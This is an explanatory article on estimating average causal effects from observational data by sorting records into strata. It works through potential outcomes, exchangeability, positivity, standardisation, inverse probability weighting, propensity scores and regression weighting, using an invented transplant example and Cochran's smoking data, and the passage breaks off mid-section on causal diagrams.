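# Estimating average causal effects by stratifying observational data: exchangeability, positivity and empty strata

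## What is an average causal effect, and why do records not show it directly?

The average causal effect of a treatment, also called the average treatment effect, is the mean outcome a population would have if everybody received the treatment, minus the mean outcome if nobody did. The treatment might be a drug, an operation or a job-training scheme. The most direct way to measure the effect is an experiment that assigns the treatment at random. Often nobody has run one, and researchers have only observational data, which are records of people who received the treatment or went without it because of choices that they or their doctors made.

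One long-established method for such data sorts the records into strata, groups of people who share the same background characteristics. It compares treated with untreated people inside each stratum and then averages the results. Each stratum must contain both treated and untreated people, and the two groups must be comparable. Explaining these requirements takes a precise definition of a causal effect. Under the usual definition, each person has two possible outcomes, one with treatment and one without, and only one of them happens.

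### Two outcomes for every patient

Hernán and Robins (2020) illustrate the idea in their textbook *Causal Inference* with a made-up population of 20 heart patients borrowed from Greek myth. Some patients receive a transplant (A = 1) and the others do not (A = 0). Five days later, each patient is either dead (Y = 1) or alive (Y = 0).

Every patient also has two potential outcomes: Y^1, the outcome with a transplant, and Y^0, the outcome without one. Zeus received a heart and died. If he would have lived without it, then he has Y^1 = 1 and Y^0 = 0, and the transplant killed him. Hera received a heart and lived. If she would also have lived without it, the transplant made no difference for her.

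The table below lists both potential outcomes for each person, whether that person received a heart, and the one outcome that real records would contain.

| Patient | Y^0 | Y^1 | A | Y^0 on record | Y^1 on record |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Rheia | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| Kronos | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Demeter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| Hades | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| Hestia | 0 | 0 | 1 | ? | 0 |
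| Poseidon | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? | 0 |
| Hera | 0 | 0 | 1 | ? | 0 |
| Zeus | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? | 1 |
| Artemis | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Apollo | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Leto | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| Ares | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? | 1 |
| Athena | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? | 1 |
| Hephaestus | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? | 1 |
| Aphrodite | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? | 1 |
| Polyphemus | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? | 1 |
| Persephone | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? | 1 |
| Hermes | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? | 0 |
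| Hebe | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? | 0 |
| Dionysus | 1 | 0 | 1 | ? | 0 |

Start with the two complete columns. Ten of the 20 would die if all of them received a heart, and ten of the 20 would die if none did. For an outcome that is either 0 or 1, the mean is simply the share of people who have it, in this case the risk of death. Writing E for a mean over the population, the average treatment effect is

E[Y^1] − E[Y^0] = 10/20 − 10/20 = 0.

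The average effect is zero even though the transplant changes the outcome for 12 of the 20 patients. It kills six (Zeus among them) and saves six others. Of the remaining eight, four would die either way and four would live either way. If we count +1 for each patient killed and −1 for each patient saved, the 20 individual effects also average zero. The difference between two averages always equals the average of the differences, so we can calculate the average effect from the average outcomes with and without the transplant, without knowing both outcomes for the same person.

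### What the records contain

A real researcher has only the right-hand side of the table. Each patient either received a heart or did not, so half of the 40 potential outcomes are missing. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in a 1986 paper. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) use the same term in *Causal Inference*, a review article that shares its main title with the textbook.

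Even the half that is present depends on an assumption called consistency, which is that a person's recorded outcome equals their potential outcome under the treatment they received. For Zeus, that means his recorded death is his Y^1. Consistency can fail. If Zeus would survive surgery by one surgeon and die under another, "what happens to Zeus with a transplant" has no single answer. Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, gives the example of hospitals that adopt a prenatal programme but carry it out badly, so their death rates are not the rates that the programme as designed would have produced. Problems also arise when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. With vaccines, for example, a person's risk of infection depends partly on whether their neighbours were vaccinated. The transplant example assumes that none of these problems occur.

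The true average effect of a transplant on the risk of death is zero here, but comparing the two groups doesn't show this, even if we assume consistency. Thirteen patients received a heart and seven of them died, a risk of 54%. Seven patients did not receive one and three of them died, a risk of 43%. The ratio of the two risks is 1.26, which would mean that transplants raise the risk of death by about a quarter if we read it as a causal effect.

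The complete columns show that the treated and untreated patients would have had different risks even if nobody had been treated. Y^0 is the outcome each patient would have had without a new heart. Of the 13 patients who received one, 7 would have died without it, a risk of 7/13, compared with 3/7 for the patients who did go without. The treated patients were sicker to begin with: 69% were in critical condition before the operation, compared with 43% of the others. This is confounding, a difference in risk between treated and untreated people that would exist even if both received the same treatment.

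A little algebra separates the two ingredients of the raw comparison. Write E[Y^0 | A = 1] for the mean of Y^0 among the people who were in fact treated, and likewise for the others. Then

E[Y^1 | A = 1] − E[Y^0 | A = 0]
= (E[Y^1 | A = 1] − E[Y^0 | A = 1]) + (E[Y^0 | A = 1] − E[Y^0 | A = 0]).

The left side is the raw difference. On the right, the expression in the first pair of brackets is the effect of the transplant on those who had one, and the expression in the second pair is confounding. With the numbers put in, 7/13 − 3/7 = (7/13 − 7/13) + (7/13 − 3/7). The transplant contributes nothing on average and confounding contributes all 11 percentage points. In real data a researcher sees only the total, because E[Y^0 | A = 1] consists entirely of question marks. (Sorting these patients by severity brings the answer back to zero, which is the subject of the next section.)

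Confounding can reverse the apparent direction of a real effect, as well as make an effect appear where there is none. Hernán and Robins describe a hypothetical case in which aspirin halves five-year mortality, but doctors prescribe it mainly to people at high risk of dying from heart disease. People who take aspirin then die at 1.5 times the rate of those who don't, so a physician who relied on the raw figures would withhold a drug that saves lives.

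### What a coin toss does

The condition that failed in the transplant records is called exchangeability. Treated and untreated groups are exchangeable if they would have the same outcomes under the same treatment. For averages, this comes to two equations:

E[Y^1 | A = 1] = E[Y^1 | A = 0] and E[Y^0 | A = 1] = E[Y^0 | A = 0].

Exchangeability means that the two groups would have swapped death rates if they had swapped treatments. Their recorded death rates can still be very different. If the recorded rates were the same, the treatment would have no average effect on death.

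Random assignment produces this. A patient's two potential outcomes can be treated here as settled before anyone decides on a treatment, like the patient's genes, so a coin toss is unrelated to them. In a large enough group, the patients who get heads and those who get tails will therefore have the same proportion who would die without a transplant and the same proportion who would die with one.

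Hernán and Robins illustrate this with an ideal trial in a near-infinite population, where 30% of the treated and 60% of the untreated die. If the research assistants had misread their instructions and treated the other group instead, the percentages would be the same, because the groups are exchangeable and it makes no difference which one is treated. The raw comparison in this trial therefore correctly shows that the treatment halves the risk of death.

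Labrecque breaks the reasoning into steps that fill in a table with four empty cells. In his invented example, hospitals that ran the prenatal programme had 2.3 newborn deaths per 1,000 births, and hospitals that did not had 2.6. Consistency fills two cells: 2.3 is what the programme hospitals would have with the programme, and 2.6 is what the other hospitals would have without it. That leaves the two cells that nobody can observe, namely the programme hospitals without the programme and the other hospitals with it. If chance decided which hospitals ran it, exchangeability allows a researcher to copy the 2.6 and the 2.3 across into them. Each column now contains the same number twice, its average is that number, and the effect is 2.3 − 2.6 = −0.3 deaths per 1,000 births. In symbols, the argument for the treated side is

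E[Y | A = 1] = E[Y^1 | A = 1] = E[Y^1],

where consistency justifies the first equals sign and exchangeability the second. The untreated side works the same way.

The reasoning also requires a number to copy, so there must be both treated and untreated patients. This requirement is easy to miss because a coin toss meets it automatically, giving every patient some chance of treatment and some chance of going without. That condition is called positivity. The coin need not be fair. In the ideal trial it is loaded, so that more people end up treated than untreated, and the reasoning still holds. But if the coin had two heads, every patient would be assigned to the same group, and we could not learn anything about the other group from the trial, however much data it produced.

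Treatment is not randomly assigned in observational data, so a researcher has to argue for both exchangeability and positivity. The records give some evidence about positivity, because a researcher can look for treated and untreated people. Exchangeability is harder to check. Testing it in the transplant data would require comparing E[Y^0 | A = 1] with E[Y^0 | A = 0], and the records contain only the second. We know that the treated patients would have died more often even without a transplant only because the patients are fictional and their creators supplied both potential outcomes for each one.

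### Identification and estimation

The ratio of 1.26 is misleading for a reason unrelated to the small number of patients. If we suppose, as Hernán and Robins do, that each of the 20 patients stands for a billion identical patients, the ratio is still 1.26 and still wrong. Twenty patients are also too few to conclude anything about transplants, but that is a separate problem.

The records don't show the average effect because many different complete tables fit them. If we replace every question mark with a survival, seven of 20 patients would die with a transplant and three of 20 without, so the average effect is +0.20 and transplants raise the risk of death on average. If we replace every question mark with a death instead, 14 of 20 would die with a transplant and 16 of 20 without, so the effect is −0.10 and transplants lower the risk. Both tables match every recorded fact, as does the original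 table with its effect of zero. All three would still match if the records contained a billion copies of each patient, so a larger sample would not identify the correct one.

An effect is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine a single value for it. Consistency alone does not identify the average effect of the transplant, but consistency, exchangeability and positivity together would, as they do in the ideal trial.

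The remaining task after identification is estimation, which means calculating the identified quantity from a finite sample. Hernán and Robins imagine a vast population in which 57% would die untreated, and a random sample of 20 people in which only ten, or 50%, would. The seven-point gap is due to chance and tends to shrink as the sample grows. Chance can also unbalance a small randomized trial. With only 20 patients, assignment by coin toss may put most of the sickest in one group. A larger trial reduces this problem too. But if confounding has distorted a comparison, a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more precise.

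### From field trials to patient records

The two-outcome way of thinking began with a 1923 essay on crop experiments, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman wrote in Polish. The relevant section appeared in English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. Neyman wanted to compare varieties sown on the plots of a single field, and he pictured one urn for each variety. Each urn contains one ball per plot, labelled with the "unknown potential yield" of that variety on that plot. When someone draws a ball from one urn, the balls for the same plot disappear from all the others, because a plot sown with one variety cannot show what it would have yielded with another. The missing balls correspond to the question marks in the transplant table.

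Neyman proved that this loss does not bias the comparison. If an experimenter draws plots at random for each of two varieties, the expected difference between their average yields equals the true difference between the varieties over the whole field. The missing balls do affect the margin of error, because its exact size depends on r, the correlation between the yields that the two varieties would give on the same plot. No plot yields both, so nobody can calculate r directly. Neyman advised taking r = 1, which at worst overstates the uncertainty.

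For half a century this framework remained mostly a theory of experiments. Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, extended it to observational data. Rubin recommended randomisation wherever possible, but concluded that using carefully controlled non-randomised data is "a reasonable and necessary procedure in many cases". Wang and colleagues credit Robins with extending the framework in 1986 to treatments that change over time.

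### Dawid's objection

Some statisticians are uncomfortable with reasoning about outcomes that never happen, and the best-known critic is Philip Dawid. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000), he pointed out that nobody can observe these outcomes or check the modelling assumptions about them, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He called counterfactual arguments "unnecessary and potentially misleading" for working out the likely effects of a treatment.

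Different individual effects can produce the same ten deaths in each column of the transplant table. If the same ten patients die with or without a transplant, the operation affects nobody. It could also kill ten patients and save the other ten. In the original table, it kills six and saves six. A randomised trial that recorded only treatment and death could not distinguish these three cases, however many patients it enrolled, because each patient contributes to only one column.

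But the average effect is zero in all three. It depends only on the mean of Y^1 and the mean of Y^0, which can come from different people, so it doesn't matter how the two columns line up patient by patient. The objection is therefore more to the paired outcomes than to the average effect, which Dawid's own alternative keeps. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2021), he considers a person with a headache who is deciding whether to take aspirin. That person needs one probability distribution for how long the headache will last with aspirin and another for how long it will last without it. The average causal effect is the difference between the means of these distributions, and defining it doesn't require a pair of outcomes for the same headache.

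The objection has real force against more ambitious questions, such as how many of the seven patients who died after receiving a heart were killed by the transplant. In the invented table, four of them (Zeus, Hephaestus, Aphrodite and Polyphemus) would have lived without it. A court might want that number, but it depends on how the table's columns line up, and Wang and colleagues note that even data from randomised experiments cannot reveal this. Dawid has continued to press the point. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) replies to proposals by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others for choosing treatments patient by patient, and calls their approach "dangerously misguided".

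In 1935, Neyman called it "uninteresting and academic" to ask about effects on single plots when the averages are identical, in a remark that *Problem of causal inference*, a section of an online textbook, reproduces. His view is easier to accept for barley than for the six patients whom the transplant kills. Still, a comparison of averages can only show the average effect, not the effect on each plot or patient.

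*Formalising causal inference as prediction on a target population* (Höltgen and Williamson, 2024) keeps potential outcomes but makes them less mysterious by treating the two means as predictions about a specific group of people, one for each treatment. If a hospital then gives every patient in that group a heart transplant, it can check the prediction for Y^1 by counting the deaths. Either mean can be observed on its own, but the hospital can never learn what would have happened to those same patients without transplants.

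## How does sorting records into strata recover the average effect?

The transplant records gave a misleading risk ratio of 1.26 because the patients who received hearts were sicker than those who did not. If the hospital also recorded who was in critical condition before the operation, we can define a covariate L that equals 1 for those patients and 0 for everyone else. The two values of L sort the 20 patients into two strata.

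| Condition | Received a heart | Died | No heart | Died |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Non-critical (L = 0) | 4 | 1 (25%) | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| Critical (L = 1) | 9 | 6 (67%) | 3 | 2 (67%) |

Within each stratum, patients died at the same rate with or without a heart transplant, so the apparent harm disappears. Turning these two comparisons into an average effect for all 20 patients requires an assumption and a formula.

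### Comparable within each stratum

The assumption is conditional exchangeability: within each stratum, treated and untreated people would have the same average outcome under the same treatment. In symbols,

E[Y^a | A = 1, L = l] = E[Y^a | A = 0, L = l]

for every stratum l, both when a = 1 (treatment) and when a = 0 (no treatment). We can check this against the complete table of potential outcomes. Of the nine critical patients who received hearts, six would have died without one. Of the three critical patients who went without, two died. Both risks are 2/3. Among non-critical patients the corresponding risks are both 1/4, and the figures for Y^1 match in the same way. So the two groups, which were not exchangeable overall, are exactly exchangeable once we sort them by severity.

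An experimenter could produce this pattern by randomising treatment with different probabilities in two groups. In Hernán and Robins's example, each critical patient has a 75% chance of treatment and each non-critical patient has a 50% chance. This amounts to two separate randomised trials, each valid on its own. Bias arises only when someone pools the trials and ignores their different treatment probabilities.

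Wager (2024), in *Causal Inference: A Statistical Learning Approach*, cites an experiment by Arceneaux, Gerber and Green on phone calls urging people in Michigan and Iowa to vote. The chance of getting a call ranged from 1% to 15%, depending on the state and how competitive the local congressional race was. Comparing everyone called with everyone not called would mix the effect of the calls with differences between the districts.

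The researcher analyses observational records as if coin tosses had decided who was treated, with odds that depended only on the recorded covariates. If the odds did depend only on those covariates, nothing else about the patients, measured or unmeasured, can bias the comparison. *Assignment to Treatment Group on the Basis of a Covariate* (Rubin, 1977) makes this point for assignment based solely on one recorded covariate. The next section is about whether doctors and patients ever behave enough like the two coins.

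*Causal assumptions*, a chapter of online notes from the University of Oxford, gives "conditional ignorability" and "causal sufficiency" as other names for the assumption, and economists often call it "selection on observables".

### The standardisation formula

The quantity we want is E[Y^a], the mean outcome if everybody in the population received treatment a. The derivation takes three lines.

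The mean for a whole population is the average of its stratum means, with each stratum counting in proportion to its size:

E[Y^a] = Σ_l E[Y^a | L = l] × Pr(L = l).

Here Σ_l adds up over all the strata, and Pr(L = l) is the share of the population in stratum l. The formula is arithmetic and needs no assumption. But we can't compute it from the data yet, because E[Y^a | L = l] includes people who did not receive treatment a, whose Y^a is unknown.

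Conditional exchangeability removes them. If treated and untreated people in a stratum have the same mean Y^a, then the people who did receive a can represent the whole stratum:

E[Y^a] = Σ_l E[Y^a | A = a, L = l] × Pr(L = l).

This line also uses positivity, since a stratum in which nobody received a has no one to do the representing.

Consistency supplies the last step, because it allows us to replace Y^a with the recorded Y for people who received a:

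E[Y^a] = Σ_l E[Y | A = a, L = l] × Pr(L = l).

Everything on the right-hand side is now in the records. Epidemiologists and demographers call the calculation standardisation.

For the transplants, 8 of the 20 patients (40%) are non-critical and 12 (60%) are critical. The standardised risk with a transplant is

1/4 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

The risk without one, calculated from the same four numbers, is also 0.5. The risk ratio falls from 1.26 to 1 and the average effect is zero, which is correct.

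It helps to see what went wrong before. The raw risks are averages of the same stratum risks, 1/4 and 2/3, but with different weights for the two groups:

- with a heart: 4/13 × 1/4 + 9/13 × 2/3 = 7/13
- without a heart: 4/7 × 1/4 + 3/7 × 2/3 = 3/7

Critical patients make up 9/13 of the first average and 3/7 of the second. Standardisation gives both averages the same mix of patients, so a difference in the mix can no longer be mistaken for an effect of the transplant.

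The best-known real illustration comes from William Cochran's 1968 paper *The effectiveness of adjustment by subclassification in removing bias in observational studies* ("subclassification" means stratification). Cochran took death rates for smokers and non-smokers from three studies, which Sabbaghi (2021), in *Introduction to Fundamental Concepts in Causal Inference*, describes as a six-year Canadian study, a five-year British one and a 20-month American one. The table shows deaths per 1,000 person-years before and after adjustment for age, as given in *Matching and Subclassification*, a chapter of the textbook *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*.

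| Smoking group | Canada | UK | US |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Non-smokers | 20.2 → 20.2 | 11.3 → 11.3 | 13.5 → 13.5 |
| Cigarettes | 20.5 → 29.5 | 14.1 → 14.8 | 13.5 → 21.2 |
| Cigars or pipes | 35.5 → 19.8 | 20.7 → 11.0 | 17.4 → 13.7 |

After adjustment for age, cigarette smokers have the highest death rate in Canada, Britain and the United States, and cigar and pipe smokers die at about the same rate as non-smokers. In the raw figures, cigarettes look harmless in Canada and the United States, and pipe smoking looks more dangerous than cigarettes in Canada, because the groups differ in age. The Canadian cigar and pipe smokers were 65.9 years old on average, the non-smokers 54.9 and the cigarette smokers 50.5. Adjustment hardly changes the British cigarette figure, as one would expect, because British cigarette smokers and non-smokers were almost the same age on average (49.8 and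 49.1).

Smokers and non-smokers differed in more than age. The adjusted rates show the causal effect of smoking only if smokers and non-smokers of the same age were otherwise comparable.

### Reweighting the patients

Inverse probability weighting gives the same answer by counting some patients as more than one person, instead of averaging over strata.

Four of the eight non-critical patients did not receive a heart transplant, and one of those four died. Each of the four represents two patients, so we would expect two deaths if all eight had gone without a transplant. Among the 12 critical patients, three did not receive a transplant, and two of them died. Each of the three represents four patients, so we would expect eight deaths if all 12 had gone without. This gives ten expected deaths among the 20 patients, a risk of 0.5 without transplants.

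The weights of 2 and 4 are one divided by the probability of the treatment that the patient received. A non-critical patient had a 4/8 probability of not receiving a new heart, so the weight for those who didn't receive one is 1 ÷ (4/8) = 2. For critical patients, that probability was 3/12, so the weight is 1 ÷ (3/12) = 4. Among patients who received new hearts, the weights are 2 for non-critical patients and 4/3 for critical patients. The nine critical patients with new hearts therefore count as 12 people, and their six deaths count as eight. Adding the two weighted deaths from the non-critical stratum again gives ten deaths out of 20 people.

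The two reweighted groups together form what Hernán and Robins call a pseudo-population, in which every patient appears once with a transplant and once without. It has 40 members, and severity no longer has anything to do with treatment: 60% of those with transplants are critical, and so are 60% of those without. A raw comparison is therefore safe in the pseudo-population even though it wasn't in the original one. The general formula is

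E[Y^a] = E[ 1(A = a) × Y / Pr(A = a | L) ],

where 1(A = a) equals 1 for people who received a and 0 for everybody else. The idea is older than its use for causal effects. Horvitz and Thompson proposed it in 1952 for surveys that sample some people with higher probability than others.

Weighting and standardisation must give the same answer. In a stratum of n people, m of whom received treatment a, weighting multiplies the deaths among those m people by n/m. Standardisation multiplies their death rate, deaths/m, by n, which gives the same number. Hernán and Robins prove this algebraically, without mentioning potential outcomes. So agreement between the two methods is not evidence for exchangeability. If the strata leave out something important, both methods will be wrong by the same amount.

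Wager shows that, with a limited number of strata, weights based on the shares actually treated usually give a more precise answer in large samples than weights based on the true probabilities, even when the experimenter knows those probabilities. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the eight non-critical patients receive hearts, and six of them do. The true probability of 1/2 gives everyone a weight of 2, so the six count as 12 people and the other two count as four, although each group should stand for all eight patients in the stratum. The observed shares give the six weights of 4/3 and the two weights of 4, so each group counts as eight people, which corrects for the luck of the toss. Wager warns against extending this result to cases with many or continuous covariates, where researchers have to model the probabilities and the model may be wrong.

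### One number in place of many covariates

Severity alone gives two strata. Twenty yes-or-no covariates give 2^20, which is more than a million, and most of those strata will not contain both treated and untreated people. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, found a way to merge strata without losing comparability. The propensity score is the probability of being treated given the covariates,

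e(L) = Pr(A = 1 | L),

and it is enough to group people who have the same score, even if their covariates are quite different.

In an invented group of 300 patients who all have a score of 0.3, 100 are old men with mild disease and 200 are young women with severe disease. Since 30% of each type receive treatment, the treated group has 30 men and 60 women, and the untreated group has 70 men and 140 women. Both groups are one-third old men and two-thirds young women, so they can be compared without matching any treated woman to an old man.

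Balance on the recorded covariates is not yet exchangeability, which concerns potential outcomes. Rosenbaum and Rubin's proof that exchangeability carries over starts from a slightly stronger version of it, in which treatment is independent of the pair (Y^0, Y^1) within each stratum. Then

Pr(A = 1 | Y^0, Y^1, e(L))
= E[ Pr(A = 1 | Y^0, Y^1, L) | Y^0, Y^1, e(L) ]
= E[ e(L) | Y^0, Y^1, e(L) ]
= e(L).

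The middle step uses the exchangeability assumption that, given L, a patient's chance of treatment is e(L) whatever their potential outcomes. Everyone in the group has the same e(L), so within the group treatment is independent of the potential outcomes, as if we had flipped the same weighted coin for each patient.

Merging any further would not work. In the transplant example, the scores are 0.5 for non-critical patients and 0.75 for critical ones, and combining the two strata brings the estimate back to 1.26.

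The score is known in an experiment, but researchers have to estimate it in observational data, usually with a statistical model that predicts treatment from the covariates. Rosenbaum and Rubin did this for 1,515 patients with coronary artery disease, 590 of whom had bypass surgery while the rest took drugs. They estimated each patient's score from the recorded covariates, ranked the patients by score and divided them into five strata of 303. The top stratum contained 234 surgical patients and the bottom one contained 26.

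They then checked the balance of each of 74 covariates using the F statistic, a measure of imbalance that averages about 1 under random assignment. Stratification reduced the median F from 10.9 to 0.2 and the largest from 51.8 to 3.6. This is better balance than would be expected from random assignment within the five strata.

The study was not necessarily better than a randomised trial, because random assignment also tends to balance characteristics that nobody recorded, which the propensity score can't do. Rubin and Rosenbaum (2012) write in *Reducing Bias in Observational Studies Using Subclassification on the Propensity Score*, a reprint of their follow-up work, that sorting people on observed characteristics "can only control the bias due to imbalances in observed covariates".

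### How many strata are enough?

Patients in the same fifth of the ranking don't have identical scores, so some of the original imbalance must remain within each stratum. Rosenbaum and Rubin chose five strata based on Cochran's 1968 paper, which found that for many continuous distributions, five strata remove at least 90% of the bias that comes from the covariate used to form them.

A few strata can remove most of the bias from age because treated and untreated patients in the same narrow stratum can't differ much in age. For example, if patients are spread evenly between the ages of 40 and 90, and their chance of treatment rises steadily from 25% at 40 to 75% at 90, treated patients are on average 8.3 years older than untreated ones. Splitting the patients at age 65 reduces the average gap within strata to 2.2 years, and using five ten-year strata reduces it to less than five months. If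 the risk of death rises by the same amount with every year of age, the bias shrinks in proportion to the gap, so two strata remove 73% of the bias and five remove 96%.

The last few per cent can still matter, because adding records does not reduce them unless the number of strata also grows. Cochran treated this informally and only for a single continuous covariate. Cattaneo and Farrell (2011) worked out the large-sample theory for estimators of this kind with any number of continuous covariates.

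Having more strata is not costly in itself. Wager shows that in large samples, the variance of the stratified estimate is approximately 1/n times

Var[τ(L)] + E[ σ₁²(L)/e(L) + σ₀²(L)/(1 − e(L)) ],

where n is the number of records, τ(L) is the average effect in a stratum, and σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of Y^1 and Y^0 within it. The number of strata does not appear. What does the damage is a score close to 0 or 1, because then one of the denominators is tiny and the estimate depends on a handful of people.

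### Whose average is it?

The researcher chooses which population supplies the weights for standardisation. Rubin wrote of averaging over "the relevant population", which leaves that choice open. In an invented example in *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, cigarette smokers die at rates of 20, 40 and 60 per 100,000 in three age groups, from youngest to oldest. The average is 29 when weighted by their own, mostly young, ages and 51 when weighted by the ages of pipe smokers. Both averages are correct, but for different age distributions. In Cochran's table, adjustment leaves the non-smokers' rates unchanged, which is what happens when their own ages are the standard, so the adjusted figures compare the groups as if they all had the ages of non-smokers.

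If the effect is the same in every stratum, the choice of weights doesn't change the average effect. In the transplant example, the effect is zero in both strata, so any weighted average is also zero. But effects often vary across strata, and then two analysts with the same strata and records can report different average effects if they weight the strata differently.

Wager gives a hypothetical example in which some teenagers in two cities are offered cash not to smoke. The offers are random within each city, but teenagers in Geneva are more likely to get one.

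| City | Teenagers | Share offered cash | Smokers, with offer | Smokers, without | Difference (points) |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Palo Alto | 2,641 | 5.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% | −1.7 |
| Geneva | 5,188 | 17.9% | 37.6% | 46.5% | −8.9 |

The offer reduces smoking in both cities. But in the pooled data, 32.6% of teenagers with the offer smoke, compared with 31.2% of those without it, because Geneva has more offers and more smokers. Standardisation weights each city's effect by its number of teenagers, which gives an average effect of −6.5 percentage points.

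Many researchers would instead fit a linear regression of smoking on an indicator for the offer and an indicator for each city, and report the coefficient on the offer. That coefficient is −7.7 rather than −6.5, even though the regression also compares teenagers only within their own city.

The reason lies in the formula for the coefficient. With an indicator for every stratum, least squares gives

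coefficient = Σ (A − p) × Y ÷ Σ (A − p)²,

where the sums run over all the people and p is the share treated in each person's stratum. Look at one stratum of n people. Its np treated members each contribute (1 − p) × Y to the top, and its n(1 − p) untreated members each contribute −p × Y. Together they contribute

n × p × (1 − p) × (mean Y of the treated − mean Y of the untreated).

The same stratum adds np(1 − p)² + n(1 − p)p² to the bottom, which simplifies to np(1 − p). So the coefficient is an average of the differences within strata, but each stratum has weight n × p × (1 − p) instead of n. A stratum counts most when half its members are treated, and less and less as p approaches 0 or 1. (What happens at exactly 0 or 1 is a matter for the section on empty strata.)

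In the example, Palo Alto has 34% of the teenagers but gets only 16% of the weight in the regression, because so few teenagers there received the offer. The table below compares this weighting with some others.

| Weight for each city | Palo Alto | Geneva | Average effect (points) |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| All teenagers, n | 34% | 66% | −6.5 |
| Regression, n × p × (1 − p) | 16% | 84% | −7.7 |
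| Teenagers with the offer, n × p | 14% | 86% | −7.9 |
| Teenagers without it, n × (1 − p) | 37% | 63% | −6.3 |

The regression estimate is close to the effect on those who received the offer because, when only a small share of each stratum is treated, 1 − p is close to 1 and the weight n × p × (1 − p) is nearly n × p.

Standardisation and regression can even disagree about the direction of an effect. Suppose one stratum has 900 people, 2% of them treated, and the treatment raises the outcome by 2. A second stratum has 100 people, half of them treated, and the treatment lowers the outcome by 4. Standardisation gives 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = +1.4. The regression weights are 17.64 and 25, so the smaller stratum gets 59% of the weight and the coefficient is −1.5. Somebody deciding whether to treat all 1,000 people would want the standardised estimate.

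A reasonable argument for the regression weights is that they can make the estimate more precise. The difference between two group means is most precise when the groups are the same size, and if outcomes are equally variable in every stratum, that precision is proportional to n × p × (1 − p). So if the effect is also the same in every stratum, the regression gives the most precise estimate of it. The two cities meet neither condition. When effects differ, the regression coefficient is an average effect for a population that nobody chose, weighted toward strata where close to half the records were treated.

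Researchers using regression can avoid the problem by letting the effect differ between strata. They add the product of the treatment and each stratum indicator to the model, use the fitted model to predict everyone's outcome with and without treatment, and average the difference over the whole sample. Wager notes that with indicators for strata this is equivalent to stratification, so for the two cities it gives −6.5 again.

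An overall average is sometimes the wrong thing to report. A doctor who can see that a patient is in critical condition should use the effect among critical patients. Hernán and Robins suggest that the average over everyone is more useful when the decision to treat can't depend on L because L won't be available for future patients, for example because it is expensive to measure.

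## When are treated and untreated people in a stratum comparable?

Sorting the transplant patients by severity gave the right answer because the invented patients were exchangeable within each stratum. They are no longer exchangeable if, as Hernán and Robins suppose, doctors prefer to transplant hearts into non-smokers and nobody records who smokes. Among patients in critical condition, heart recipients then include fewer smokers than the other patients, so the recipients would have done better even without the operation.

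An invented example shows how much this can distort the estimated effect. Half of 1,000 critical patients smoke, and doctors give hearts to 80% of the non-smokers and 20% of the smokers. The transplant has no effect on anyone's survival, so 40% of non-smokers and 80% of smokers die with or without it.

| Critical patients | Received a heart | Died | No heart | Died |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :---: |
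| Non-smokers | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Smokers | 100 | 80 (80%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 240 (48%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

The hospital's records contain only the bottom row, in which transplants appear to cut the risk of death by a third. Stratifying by severity doesn't help, because all 1,000 patients are already in the same stratum.

### Why the records cannot settle the question

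The records don't show what would have happened to the 500 recipients if they had not received new hearts, so the hospital cannot check whether they were comparable with the other 500 patients.

Suppose that at a second hospital, doctors ignore smoking and transplants do lower the risk from 72% to 48%. Its records have the same bottom row. The average effect among critical patients is zero at the first hospital and −24 percentage points at the second, but no statistical test can distinguish the hospitals, because their data are identical.

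If the first hospital starts to record smoking, it can stratify by both severity and smoking and get the right answer. But the analyst still has to assume that, among critical patients who smoke, those who received a heart are comparable with those who didn't. This assumption is as untestable as the old one, and it could fail if, for example, doctors also favour patients who have family to look after them. Hernán and Robins call the conditions for drawing causal conclusions from observational data "often heroic". They advise researchers to measure many of the variables that influence both treatment and outcome, which makes exchangeability more plausible but never confirms it.

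How plausible exchangeability is depends on why some people get the treatment and others don't. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, argue that the case for exchangeability is strongest when researchers understand what drives the choice of treatment and have measured it. Researchers come close to this when they study a clinic that prescribes a drug by a written rule based on a blood test in the patient's file.

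### Which covariates to stratify on

We don't need to stratify by every covariate that differs between treated and untreated people. For example, surgeons give a heart to a patient with compatible HLA genes, which affect whether the body rejects a transplant, so recipients may differ from other patients in these genes. Hernán and Robins explain that this difference is harmless if the genes don't predict death among patients with the same severity and treatment.

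Stratifying on the genes could even increase the bias from smoking. Whether a patient's genes match an available heart is a matter of chance, so the variation in treatment that comes from matching helps make the comparison fair. Comparing only patients with the same genes removes this variation, and smoking then accounts for more of the remaining variation in who gets a heart.

Causal diagrams make these choices easier to see. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The diagram for severity is

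A ← L → Y.

Severity affects both treatment and death, so the raw comparison of the 20 patients was misleading, and stratifying by severity corrected it. The strata should therefore be based on common causes of treatment and outcome. The smoking example has the same diagram, except that the common cause is an unrecorded variable U instead of L.

Consequences of treatment do not belong. Suppose that a drug prevents strokes solely by lowering blood pressure, M:

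A → M → Y.

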